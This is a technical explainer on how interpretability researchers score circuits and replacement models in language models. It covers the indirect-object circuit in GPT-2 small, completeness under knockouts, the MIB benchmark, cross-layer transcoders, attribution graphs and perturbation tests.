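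Four S-inhibition heads (S for subject) then carry the signal to the end of the sentence, where they change the queries of the three name movers so that the name movers attend less to "John". The name movers attend mostly to "Mary" (average attention 0.59) and copy what they attend to. Wang and colleagues checked the copying by calculating what each name mover would output if it attended perfectly to a given name. That name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

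Two negative name movers instead lower the logits of the names they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this makes the model's predictions less confident, which would limit its loss when they are wrong. The last eight heads are backup name movers, which copy the correct name mainly when the regular name movers are missing.

### How the circuit scored

The intact model has an average logit difference of 3.56. The circuit's is 0.46 lower, so the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance.

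Wang and colleagues tested completeness with three kinds of knockout. They removed ten random subsets of the circuit, then each class of heads in turn, and the circuit and the model stayed close every time. Finally, they used a greedy search that built each set $K$ one node at a time to maximize the incompleteness score, which reached up to 3.09. After the worst of these knockouts, the circuit and the model differed almost as much as the intact model differs from one with no preference between the names. The sets found by the search usually mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues didn't explain why removing them had this effect.

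The circuit did better on minimality. For every head, there was some $K$ for which removing the head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of the model's score. That is a low threshold, and the paper acknowledges that some heads contribute little.

"Interpretability in the Wild" also scored a circuit known to be incomplete. It included the name movers, the S-inhibition heads, the previous-token heads, two induction heads and two duplicate-token heads, but left out the backup and negative name movers. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's 0.46. Leaving out the negative name movers probably narrowed the gap, since they work against the correct answer. Faithfulness alone would therefore favor the worse circuit. Later work has found other cases in which faithfulness scores rank circuits wrongly.

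Random and class-by-class knockouts showed that the naive circuit was less complete than the better one, because the model kept working after knockouts that severely impaired the naive circuit. But the greedy search, which was the strictest test, found similarly large incompleteness scores for both circuits.

### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by accident. To check that they had not missed any copies of the name movers, they knocked out all three at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had taken over the copying. They then repeated the search for heads with a direct effect on the output, with the name movers still knocked out, and added the eight strongest to the circuit.

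Before the knockout, only four of these eight behave much like name movers. Two attend to both names equally and copy both, and the other two mostly copy the subject. Wang and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that the redundancy comes from dropout, which disables random parts of a network during training so that it learns not to depend on any one of them.

This kind of redundancy makes ablating one part at a time misleading. In *Slaying the Hydra* (2026), Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues compare it to a standard puzzle about causation. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock hits first and breaks it. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken it anyway, so by a simple counterfactual test her throw made no difference. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues scored the heads with this test, the backups had an effect of 0.74 on the logit difference and the primary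 name movers only 0.14.

They fix this by holding some later components at their normal values during the ablation, so that these can't compensate. This is like stipulating that Billy's rock never hits. The primary name movers then scored higher, at 1.16 against 0.60.

Completeness under knockouts requires a circuit to include backup heads, even if they do little in the intact model, because the criterion covers what the model would do if someone damaged it. One could object that such heads are not part of how the intact model works. Whether the circuit should include them depends on what the explanation is for. Anyone who plans to disable the name movers needs to know about the backups, but they may not be needed to explain why the model just said "Mary".

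### Why exact tests need so many knockouts

The effect of removing one part of a network can depend on which other parts are present. Ablating each of the 26 heads individually would be enough to test completeness if every head added a fixed amount to the logit difference, regardless of what the other heads did. But when two sub-circuits are redundant, the effect appears only if both are damaged. With three, a researcher has to damage all three, and in general an omission might show up under only one particular combination of knockouts.

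Completeness covers every subset of the circuit, and the number of subsets doubles with each added part. A circuit with 26 heads has $2^{26}$ subsets, about 67 million, even if each head counts as a single node. For each subset, the researcher has to average over the dataset once for the circuit and once for the model. Minimality has 26 choices of the node $v$ and, for each, $2^{25}$ choices of the subset $K$ of the other nodes. That makes about 870 million combinations. A circuit made of 400 edges has about $10^{120}$ subsets.

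A partial search can disprove completeness by finding one subset with a large gap, but proving completeness requires checking every subset. For minimality, one suitable $K$ is enough to show that a head belongs in the circuit, while showing that a head is unnecessary requires checking every $K$. The finding that each head contributes at least 1% therefore holds for the data used, but 3.09 is only the largest incompleteness that a greedy search found.

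Vaidyanathan and colleagues try to avoid the full search by learning which sets are worth testing. Their method, JuntaLearner, gives each head a trainable weight, draws sets of heads at random according to the weights, ablates each set, and adjusts the weights to favor sets with large effects. It starts with large sets, to catch effects that appear only when several heads are ablated together, then shrinks them to separate the heads that matter from those that were drawn alongside them. This scales to much larger models, but it can't guarantee finding every important combination.

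Another way to find missing parts is to look at the model's mistakes. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, recomputed the name circuit's faithfulness as a recovered share and got 0.956. The circuit chose the same name as GPT-2 small on 99.5% of the sentences the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. Since there were only two possible names, the circuit correctly answered about 85% of the sentences the model got wrong. The model fails so rarely that these disagreements hardly affect an average.

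Zhang and colleagues then searched for components that would bring the errors back. They added 63 head-position pairs to the circuit and tested it on 26,000 new sentences, of which the model got 225 wrong. The share of these errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on the other sentences fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Random additions of the same size did worse, as did a control that merely biased the output. So the original circuit omits parts that influence the model's answers even when nothing is knocked out.

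### The circuit-removal test

Many later papers use a cheaper test under the same name. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks and colleagues measure faithfulness as a recovered share, and what they call completeness is the same formula applied to the rest of the model:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{removal score} = \frac{m(M\setminus C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}.$$

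Here $m$ is the average performance and $\varnothing$ is the empty circuit, with every node ablated. Faithfulness should ideally be 1, and the removal score should ideally be 0 because, without the circuit, the rest of the model should do no better than a model with every node ablated.

The removal test is a special case of completeness under knockouts. If $K=C$, then $C\setminus K$ is empty and the incompleteness score becomes $|m(\varnothing)-m(M\setminus C)|$, which is the numerator of the removal score up to sign. Faithfulness is the case where $K$ is empty. A researcher who reports both the faithfulness and removal scores has therefore checked only the smallest and largest subsets $K$.

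The removal test catches the simplest kind of redundancy. If $C_1$ and $C_2$ are fully separate and the circuit is $C_1$ alone, removing it leaves $C_2$ running and the removal score is 1. But the test can miss redundancy when the two routes share a part. Suppose an early part $A$ feeds two later parts, $B_1$ and $B_2$, and either one is enough to produce the behavior. The circuit $\{A,B_1\}$ is faithful. Removing it also removes the input that $B_2$ needs, so the model fails and the removal score is a perfect 0, even though the circuit omits $B_2$. The knockout $K=\{B_1\}$ would reveal the omission, because the circuit would fail while the model still worked through $B_2$.

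A low removal score is also easy to get, because if a behavior depends on a chain of steps, breaking any one of them is enough to stop it. A score near 0 therefore shows that a circuit contains something essential, but not that the circuit is complete. Marks and colleagues studied how two language models make verbs agree with their subjects. Their circuits consisted of SAE features and error nodes, which supply whatever the SAEs fail to reconstruct. Explaining most of the behavior took about 100 nodes in Pythia-70M, a very small model, and about 500 in Google's Gemma-2-2B, but ablating just a few of these nodes eliminated it. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits often had to be large to reproduce a behavior, but ablating the 20 highest-ranked edges reduced faithfulness below 0.1 in all four models tested.

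For the same reason, the test is poor at comparing circuit-finding methods. In *Query Circuits* (2025), circuits from different methods varied in faithfulness, but the rest of the model did uniformly badly whichever method had chosen the circuit. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) trained a program to prune GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges and applied it to seven behaviors it had not been trained on. The resulting circuits had between 480 and 1,175 edges, and removing them gave removal scores between −0.05 and 0.04. As a control, random circuits of the same size had a faithfulness of 0, so the high faithfulness of Khadka's circuits did not come from size alone.

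Removing a circuit can also destroy a behavior by damaging parts that the model uses for everything. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore also measure the damage to other tasks and subtract the average. Their basic removal measure, "kill", is 1 minus the removal score, so its ideal value is 1 and it runs in the opposite direction from the measure used by Marks and colleagues. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) also uses a scale on which 1 is ideal, but calls the measure "completeness".

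### Statistical tests of six circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) replaces the judgment of how close a score must be to its ideal value with three statistical tests. None of the tests requires a search over subsets.

The equivalence test compares the circuit and the model on one input at a time. If they are equivalent, each should outscore the other about half the time. The circuit fails if its chance of outscoring the model is detectably more than 10 percentage points away from 50%.

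In the independence test, the researcher removes the circuit and checks whether the remaining model's scores on individual inputs are still statistically related to the intact model's scores. If they are, the remaining model has kept some information relevant to the task.

The minimality test checks whether individual edges of the circuit are necessary. Shi and colleagues add a random path, which they assume is useless, to the circuit, then remove one of the path's edges and record how much the output changes. They repeat this thousands of times to estimate how much change to expect from removing a useless edge. If removing one of the circuit's own edges doesn't change the output clearly more than this, the edge counts as unnecessary, and the circuit fails the test if it has even one such edge.

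They tested two circuits that researchers had built into small transformers and four discovered in trained ones. The four discovered circuits were the name circuit, an induction circuit, a circuit for completing Python documentation, and a "greater-than" circuit, which GPT-2 small uses to continue "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
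|---|---|---|---|
| Two built-in circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Indirect object identification | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The built-in circuits show that a circuit can pass all three tests, but the equivalence test is an odd measure of closeness because it counts how often the circuit scores above the model and ignores by how much. A circuit that scored slightly below the model on every input would fail, while one that scored far above it on half the inputs and far below it on the other half would pass. Passing the equivalence or independence test also means only that the test found no evidence of a difference, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often these tests miss a real one.

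Shi and colleagues also removed edges from the failing circuits, starting with those that mattered least. The greater-than circuit lost about 50% of its edges and the name circuit about 20% with little effect on faithfulness. This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding that every head contributes, because Shi and colleagues tested edges, and a head can matter even if some of its connections don't. They also removed each edge without first knocking out other parts of the circuit. In the OR example, every edge of $C_1\cup C_2$ would look unnecessary on their test, because the other sub-circuit would compensate for its removal. The 20% may include both unnecessary edges and edges that belong to backups, and this test can't distinguish them.

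In further tests, the name and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits that contained 90% of the model, so their scores are unlikely to be due to chance. But when Shi and colleagues ablated with activations from a similar input, removing either circuit did more harm than removing the whole model. They concluded that the effect of removing a circuit is not enough to judge it. The result also casts doubt on the zero point of the removal score, which assumes that ablating the whole model does the most harm.

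More recent work also has trouble with minimality. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) applies Wang and colleagues' criteria to heads that help a model learn labels from examples in its prompt. A set of 79 heads kept about 60% of the model's preference for the correct label. A set of 189 did better than the intact model, but the paper acknowledges that a circuit with so many heads is not sparse.

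### The MIB benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, compares methods for finding circuits on shared tasks. Instead of scoring one circuit, it scores a series of circuits of increasing size. If $f(C_k)$ is the faithfulness of a circuit with a proportion $k$ of the model's edges, the two scores are

$$\mathrm{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD}=\int_0^1 |1-f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

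The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the average faithfulness across circuit sizes, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the average distance from perfect faithfulness across those sizes, so 0 is best. MIB estimates both from circuits that keep between 0.1% and 50% of the edges, and applies resampling ablation to everything else.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of an open competition on MIB's hidden test data. The best scores on five of its eleven task-model pairs follow, and the best CPR and CMD scores for a pair often came from different methods.

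| Task | Model | CMD, random circuits | Best CMD | Best CPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | GPT-2 small | 0.75 | 0.02 | 2.43 |
| Indirect object identification | Gemma-2 2B | 0.69 | 0.03 | 3.20 |
| Arithmetic | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.00 | 1.04 |
| Multiple-choice questions about colors | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.09 | 1.87 |
| Harder school science questions | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.98 |

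Entrants improved on earlier methods mainly by combining several of them, or by discarding edges whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of the data. CMD scores on the name task and arithmetic have almost no room left to improve. The science questions are harder, and the best listed score on them came from one of the earlier methods.

A CPR of 3.20 means that the circuits favored the correct name more than three times as strongly as the model did, on average across circuit sizes. This can happen when a method keeps the parts that favor the correct name and drops those that work against it. Arad and colleagues suggest that CPR may be suited to finding parts that make a model perform well, and CMD to explaining the model's whole procedure. A circuit that favors the correct name this much more strongly than the model does is unfaithful by Wang and colleagues' definition.

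*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) argues that CMD penalizes methods for correctly finding harmful parts. Because these parts have large effects, they enter the circuit early and lower its performance before the helpful parts are added.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues object that both scores give a step from 1% to 2% of the model the same weight as a step from 50% to 51%, by which point nearly any method has recovered the behavior. A series of circuits that failed completely at every size below 2% and matched the model at every size above it would have a CMD of 0.02, equal to the best result for GPT-2 small. The smallest circuits are the ones a person could hope to understand, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues propose a score that gives them more weight.

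MIB measures faithfulness and, through circuit size, something like minimality, but it doesn't test whether a circuit and the model still behave alike after knockouts. In the newest comparison, on MIB's public test data, Vaidyanathan and colleagues report that a single untuned run of JuntaLearner beat the published circuits of Matryoshka Attribution, a recent competing method, on CMD, the effect of removing the circuit, and how specific that effect was to the task. They developed JuntaLearner and two of the three measures themselves.

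## How much of the model's performance a replacement model recovers

A circuit can score well on faithfulness, completeness and minimality even though it is still made of the model's original components, often attention heads and MLP layers that do several unrelated jobs. A replacement model swaps some of these components for more interpretable ones, and researchers can run it on ordinary text. By this standard, understanding is complete to the extent that the replacement model performs as well as the original.

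### The case for a substitute that runs

A verbal explanation can have gaps that nobody notices. A replacement model has to supply an activation at every token, and later layers compute only from those activations, so anything the replacement fails to capture is missing from the rest of the computation. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) calls this a "hard" evaluation because a single error at any point can badly degrade the output.

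The test also doesn't require researchers to choose a behavior first. Wang and colleagues scored their circuit on sentences built from templates, but a replacement model can run on any text, and its loss reflects everything the original model does on that text, including behavior no researcher thought to look for. Researchers can also use the loss to compare different methods and to see whether a method improves as they enlarge it.

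Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that if a method has found the mechanisms behind a model's behavior, running only those mechanisms should roughly reproduce the behavior. If it doesn't, the method has missed important mechanisms or picked out spurious ones. They consider good reconstruction necessary but not sufficient, since a replacement model might produce the same outputs through different mechanisms.

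### What a small loss costs in training compute

The simplest version of the test uses one SAE. Researchers replace the activation $h$ at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction $\hat h$, run the remaining layers, and measure the loss. They usually report the share of performance recovered, with zero ablation as 0%.

Scores are very high when the baseline is the model with its residual stream set to zero, because this wipes out nearly everything the model has computed so far. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4, and it recovered 98.2% by this measure. Because the baseline is so lenient, they also estimated how much training compute a language model would need to reach the same loss as GPT-4 with the SAE inserted, and found that it would need 10% of what GPT-4 had used.

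The two figures can both be right because each further reduction in loss takes more compute than the one before, so most of a training run goes into the last small improvement. Bushnaq and colleagues report enough numbers to show this for a small model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They wrote its weight matrices as sums of subcomponents, each reading one direction and writing one direction, and trained a second network to estimate which subcomponents matter for each token. They then ran the model with various subcomponents removed or scaled down. The third column below is calculated from their losses, with 0% set at about 10.8, the loss of a uniform guess over the 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary.

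| What runs | Loss | Recovered share | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 2.71 | 100% | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 99.9% | 82.4% |
| Less important subcomponents scaled down at random | 2.84 | 98.4% | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 97.2% | 11.8% |
| Only subcomponents with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 96.2% | 8.0% |

The replacement model in the fourth row is closest to a usable explanation because it needs only about 205 of roughly 10,000 active subcomponents per token. It recovers 97% of the original model's performance, but the original had already reached that level after 12% of its training.

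Bushnaq and colleagues say their result compares favorably with Gao and colleagues' GPT-4 SAE, because they decomposed a whole model rather than replacing one layer. They warn that the comparison assumes both models were about equally compute-efficient. The two groups also define the measure differently. Gao and colleagues use the compute needed to train a comparable model, while Bushnaq and colleagues find the point at which their own model's training curve passed the same loss. Models with equal loss can also differ in ability, since a damaged strong model and an undertrained one may fail on different things.

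Training-compute equivalents remain rare, and newer work reports a mixture of other measures. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) uses sparse substitutes for both the MLP and attention layers of a chess model, and reports that each explains more than 60% of the variance in the output of the layer it replaces. This measures each layer separately, not the moves the model would play with all of them replaced. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaces all 32 MLPs of an image generator at once, with nothing added to correct the errors. The images keep their composition, object placement and general style, but differ from the originals in textures, small objects and sharp edges. The language results may have a similar explanation, in that replacement loses detail before it loses coarse structure.

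### Cross-layer transcoders and the full replacement model

Ameisen and colleagues replaced the computation in a model's MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $y^\ell$ is the output of that layer's MLP, the CLT computes

$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell x^\ell), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell} a^{\ell'}.$$

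The vector $a^\ell$ holds the feature activations, and JumpReLU sets any activation below a threshold to zero. The sum in the second equation collects what the features in this layer and all earlier ones write to it. Training minimizes

$$\sum_\ell \|\hat y^\ell - y^\ell\|^2 + \lambda \sum_\ell \sum_i \tanh\!\big(c\,\|W_{\text{dec},i}^\ell\|\,a_i^\ell\big),$$

where $W_{\text{dec},i}^\ell$ joins all the decoder vectors of feature $i$ end to end. As in an SAE, the two terms penalize reconstruction error and feature activity.

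Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, then a commercial Anthropic model. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest CLT for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

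The full replacement model uses the estimate from the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) in place of every MLP output and runs the attention layers as usual. Errors build up from layer to layer because the CLT was trained on activations from the original model, but here it receives activations that its own earlier errors have already altered.

The largest cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for the 18-layer model gave the same most likely next token as the original model on about 50% of prompts. The sample included only tokens that the original model predicted correctly and with less than 80% confidence, to leave out trivial cases, so 50% is not the rate of agreement on all text. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters whose MLPs it replaced with transcoders, but on prompts from its own tasks. Because agreement depends heavily on which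 prompts are sampled, comparing the two figures would show little about which replacement is better.

On the same test, Ameisen and colleagues found that CLTs matched the original model more often than per-layer transcoders, which write only to their own layer. Both kinds also gave much better combinations of sparsity, accuracy and interpretability than a simple baseline, the model's own neurons with weak activations set to zero. The replacement features may still differ less from the original neurons than this comparison suggests. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examined openly available transcoders and concluded that many of their features are "neurons in disguise".

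### Why the local replacement model always matches

A substitute that disagrees with the original half the time is a poor guide to what the original did on a particular prompt. For each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model. They start with the full replacement model and make two changes:

1. They fix the attention patterns, meaning how much each head attends to each position, at the values they had when the original model processed the prompt. They do the same for the scaling factors in the normalization steps.
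2. At every layer and token, they add an error node, $\varepsilon^\ell = y^\ell - \hat y^\ell$, to supply what the CLT failed to reconstruct.

Each layer now outputs $\hat y^\ell + \varepsilon^\ell$, which equals $y^\ell$ by construction, so every activation and logit matches the original exactly. Any substitute would match too, even a transcoder that always output zero, because its $\varepsilon^\ell$ would equal $y^\ell$. The exact match is therefore not evidence that the CLT and the model use the same mechanism, as Ameisen and colleagues point out.

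Error nodes have no inputs and no interpretation, so whatever passes through them remains unexplained. For example, Ameisen and colleagues sent Haiku a request, written in scrambled capitals, for malware, and Haiku refused. Almost all the active nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from.

### Attribution graphs and their scores

The two changes also make the local model easy to analyze. With attention and normalization fixed, each feature affects later features in a linear way, apart from the threshold that decides whether a feature is active. Ameisen and colleagues use this to draw an attribution graph for the prompt. The nodes are the active features, the embedded input tokens, the error nodes and the most likely outputs. The edge from a source $s$ to a target feature $t$ has weight

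$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s\to t}$ adds up every path from source to target through residual connections and the fixed attention heads. The edges coming into a feature add up to its activation before the threshold, so the graph fully accounts for each feature in terms of earlier nodes.

To measure indirect influence, they take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If $\bar A$ is the resulting matrix, then

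$$B = \bar A + \bar A^2 + \bar A^3 + \cdots = (I-\bar A)^{-1} - I$$

gives the total strength of all paths between any two nodes. Two scores come from this:

- The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that traces all the way back to the input tokens through features, without ending in an error node.
- The graph completeness score looks at one step at a time. It is the share of nodes' inputs that come from features or tokens and not from error nodes, with more weight on nodes that influence the output more. It has nothing to do with completeness under knockouts.

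The replacement score is the probability that a random walk backward from the output reaches an input token before it hits an error node. At each step, the walk follows an edge with probability equal to that edge's share of the node's input. If error nodes supply 20% of the input at every step, graph completeness is 0.80, but the replacement score is $0.8^2 = 0.64$ for paths with two steps and $0.8^4 \approx 0.41$ for paths with four.

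In one published example, for a prompt that the model completes with "telephone", a graph made with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. A graph made with per-layer transcoders had almost the same completeness, 0.78, but a replacement score of only 0.37. Shorter paths help to explain the difference. Paths are shorter with a CLT because one feature can replace a chain of similar features in successive layers. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. A shorter path has fewer chances to pass through an error node, which can raise the replacement score whether or not the model itself works in so few steps.

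A full graph can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it. They rank nodes by their influence on the output, keep the top ones until these account for a chosen share of the total (80% by default), and then prune the edges in a similar way, keeping about 98%. For scoring, the removed nodes count as error nodes. The figures for one prompt, which asks for an acronym, show the trade-off:

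| Share of influence kept | Graph completeness | Nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.87 | 236 |
| 90% | 0.83 | 137 |
| 80% | 0.70 | 55 |
| 70% | 0.58 | 27 |

Finally, a researcher sorts the remaining nodes into groups by hand and describes the ones that seem interesting. Ameisen and colleagues don't score these simplified graphs because they leave out necessary but dull parts such as "this is a math problem". *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* groups features automatically and scores the results. For two prompts about capital cities, its simplified graphs averaged 0.83 on completeness and 0.53 on the replacement score.

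Both scores measure how much of the local replacement model's computation passes through named features, but not whether the original model computes things the same way.

### Perturbation tests

Ameisen and colleagues test this by making the same change inside both models and comparing the effects. Suppose a change $\delta$ reaches the input of an MLP. The original layer's output changes by $y(x+\delta)-y(x)$. The error node keeps its old value, so the replacement's output changes by $\hat y(x+\delta)-\hat y(x)$. Nothing in the construction makes these two changes equal, so agreement between them is evidence that the replacement works like the original. They call this agreement mechanistic faithfulness.

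For the sum 36 + 59, Haiku's graph has one pathway that computes the last digit and others that estimate the size of the answer. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a first number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit was the one produced by adding 9 to itself. But when they suppressed the features for a second number ending in 9, the model answered 91, although adding 6 to itself would give a last digit of 2. They advise against reading too much into such patterns.

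They also tested the graphs on 20 prompts by ablating every feature in turn and recording the effect on the features downstream. The graph's predicted influences and the measured effects had a rank correlation of 0.72. A feature's influence through the whole graph predicted its effect on the output better than its direct edge to the output did.

The correlation is less impressive because some agreement between the edges and the intervention results is almost guaranteed. With attention fixed, a direct edge from feature A to feature B represents a linear effect that intervening on A reproduces almost automatically. If A excites B and B excites C, testing whether suppressing A also weakens C is more informative.

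The broadest test compares the entire internal state of the original and replacement models after a perturbation. One layer later, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, which means that the direction of the predicted change accounts for about 64% of the squared size of the actual one. The normalized squared error was about 0.4. Agreement got much worse over the following layers, especially for the size of the change. Larger CLTs matched the original's outputs more often but did slightly worse on this test, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that recovered performance measures understanding.

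Ameisen and colleagues conclude that their circuits may be accurate only at a very coarse level. In their case studies, they usually perturbed whole groups of features and picked the range of layers where the effect was largest. They often had to push features to negative multiples of their original activation before the output changed much.

The result of a perturbation can also depend on the transcoder more than on the model. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) used open models and several openly available cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) to retest Anthropic's claim that a model writing verse settles on a rhyme word before it writes the line. It measured how many times more likely a different rhyme word became when the corresponding feature was boosted. The highest ratio for each CLT varied by more than six orders of magnitude, and the ranking followed the CLT rather than the model. The new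 word reached probabilities between 0.48 and 0.85 with one family of CLTs but never exceeded 0.000005 with another. A researcher who tried only one of these families would have called the effect either dramatic or marginal, depending on the family.

### A substitute that skips a step

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that a CLT could reproduce every activation exactly and still have learned a different function from the model's. In a toy example of this, researchers set the weights of a small network by hand, so they knew exactly how it worked, and then trained a CLT on it.

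The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is +1 for true or −1 for false, and XOR means that exactly one of the two is true. Its first layer has four neurons:

$$e=\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad f=\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1),\quad g=\mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad h=\mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1),$$

where ReLU turns negative numbers into 0. If a is true and b is false, then $e = 1+1-1 = 1$, and on the other combinations $e$ is 0. So $e+f$ is 1 when a and b differ, and $g+h$ is 1 when c and d differ. The second layer has a single neuron,

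$$i=\mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1),$$

which is 1 only if both pairs differ. The answer therefore takes two steps, and the second step uses the results of the first.

The CLT reconstructed both layers perfectly on all 16 inputs, but under enough pressure toward sparsity it never activated a feature in the second layer. Its first-layer features worked as a lookup table. Four of them each recognized one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, then wrote the correct values to both layers at once. One can write a feature of this kind as

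$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big((a-b)+(c-d)-3\big),$$

which is 1 when a and c are true and b and d are false, and 0 for the other 15 inputs. Changing the signs in front of the two brackets gives the other three. A graph drawn from this CLT would show the answer coming straight from the inputs, with no second step. Per-layer transcoders also reconstructed everything, and they kept the second step.

The CLT's training objective favors the shortcut. The sparsity penalty depends on the norm of a feature's concatenated decoder vectors, so a feature that writes to $N$ layers with equal strength incurs about $\sqrt N$ times the penalty of one that writes to a single layer, while $N$ separate features would incur $N$ times the penalty. Once a feature is active in an early layer, extending it to later layers adds little to the penalty.

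Ordinary feature ablations would not expose the error. On the input for which the feature above is active, removing the feature's contribution to the first layer makes $e$, $g$ and the answer all fall to 0 in the real network, as the CLT's graph predicts. To catch the problem, a researcher has to intervene between the steps. Setting only $e$ to 0 changes the real network's answer from 1 to 0, but the CLT has already written the answer and still gives 1.

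The researchers looked for the same tendency in real language models. They trained a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small. The CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while the per-layer transcoders had about the same number in every layer. In Gemma-2-2B, on several dozen prompts, nearly all of the CLT's contributions to the top output came from the first two layers. The per-layer transcoders' contributions built up steadily with depth.

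Per-layer transcoders and a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) also gave different explanations of a single prediction. Given the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" from the MIT software license, Gemma-2-2B correctly predicts "sell". In the graph from per-layer transcoders, features for words about selling combine with features for lists of present-tense verbs. The verb features also responded to 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and to none of 20 controls, and suppressing them changed "sell" to "selling". The CLT graph had no counterpart to these features. In that graph, the prediction looked like pure memorization, with the output connected mostly to features in the first two layers.

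The evidence from real models is weaker than the evidence from the toy example, as the researchers admit. Nobody knows how Gemma actually does this, so the CLT might be right and the per-layer transcoders might include a step that Gemma doesn't perform. The two Gemma replacement models also came from different teams, so differences in training may explain some of the gap between them.

Readers of the work disagreed about whether a skipped step matters. One said it mattered only if it led to wrong predictions about new inputs, and suggested trying the toy model on inputs other than +1 and −1. This test can distinguish the real network from the lookup table above. With $a=2$, $b=-1$ and $c=d=1$, the real network has $e=2$ and outputs 1, while all four lookup features stay at 0. The researchers liked the suggestion but thought faithfulness required more than correct predictions, because two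 programs could multiply any pair of numbers correctly by different procedures, and their outputs would match on every new input.

Another reader asked why a one-layer account of the toy network is wrong when one layer is enough for the task. The researchers answered that a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) is supposed to show how the original network solved the task, and the original used two steps. The reader also suggested that the CLT in the license example might simply have missed a feature. The researchers replied that the sparsity penalty makes such omissions systematic. A third reader had tried one of the researchers' proposed fixes, penalizing a feature separately for each layer it writes to, on CLTs for another model, Qwen 3. It made little difference to how active the features were in each layer, so the $\sqrt N$ reduction in the penalty may not be the main cause.

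In a similar case from Anthropic's paper, a prompt asks for Copenhagen's country by analogy with Zagreb and Croatia. Per-layer transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other from layer to layer. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) merged the repeated features, and the exchange disappeared from the graph. Such merging makes CLT graphs short enough to read, but it can also delete steps. Ameisen and colleagues say that if the features really do reinforce each other in the model, the CLT is unfaithful here.

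### Explaining where attention goes

Fixing the attention patterns leaves another gap, which the scores don't measure. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph connects the first "Sally" directly to the output, which is correct but doesn't explain why the model attended to "Sally" and not some other word. The scores treat an edge through a fixed attention head as explained, so a graph like this could score well even though it leaves out the most interesting part.

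Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed this a few months later. Before rescaling, a head's attention score is a product of the residual streams at two positions, $x_q^\top W_{QK}\,x_k$, where $q$ is the position the head attends from and $k$ the position it attends to. If each stream is a sum of features $v_i$ with activations $a_i$, plus a bias and an error, the score splits into terms for pairs of features:

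$$x_q^\top W_{QK}\,x_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i^{(q)} a_j^{(k)}\; v_i^\top W_{QK}\,v_j + \text{terms with biases and errors}.$$

A researcher can sort these terms by size and see which pairs of features made the head attend where it did.

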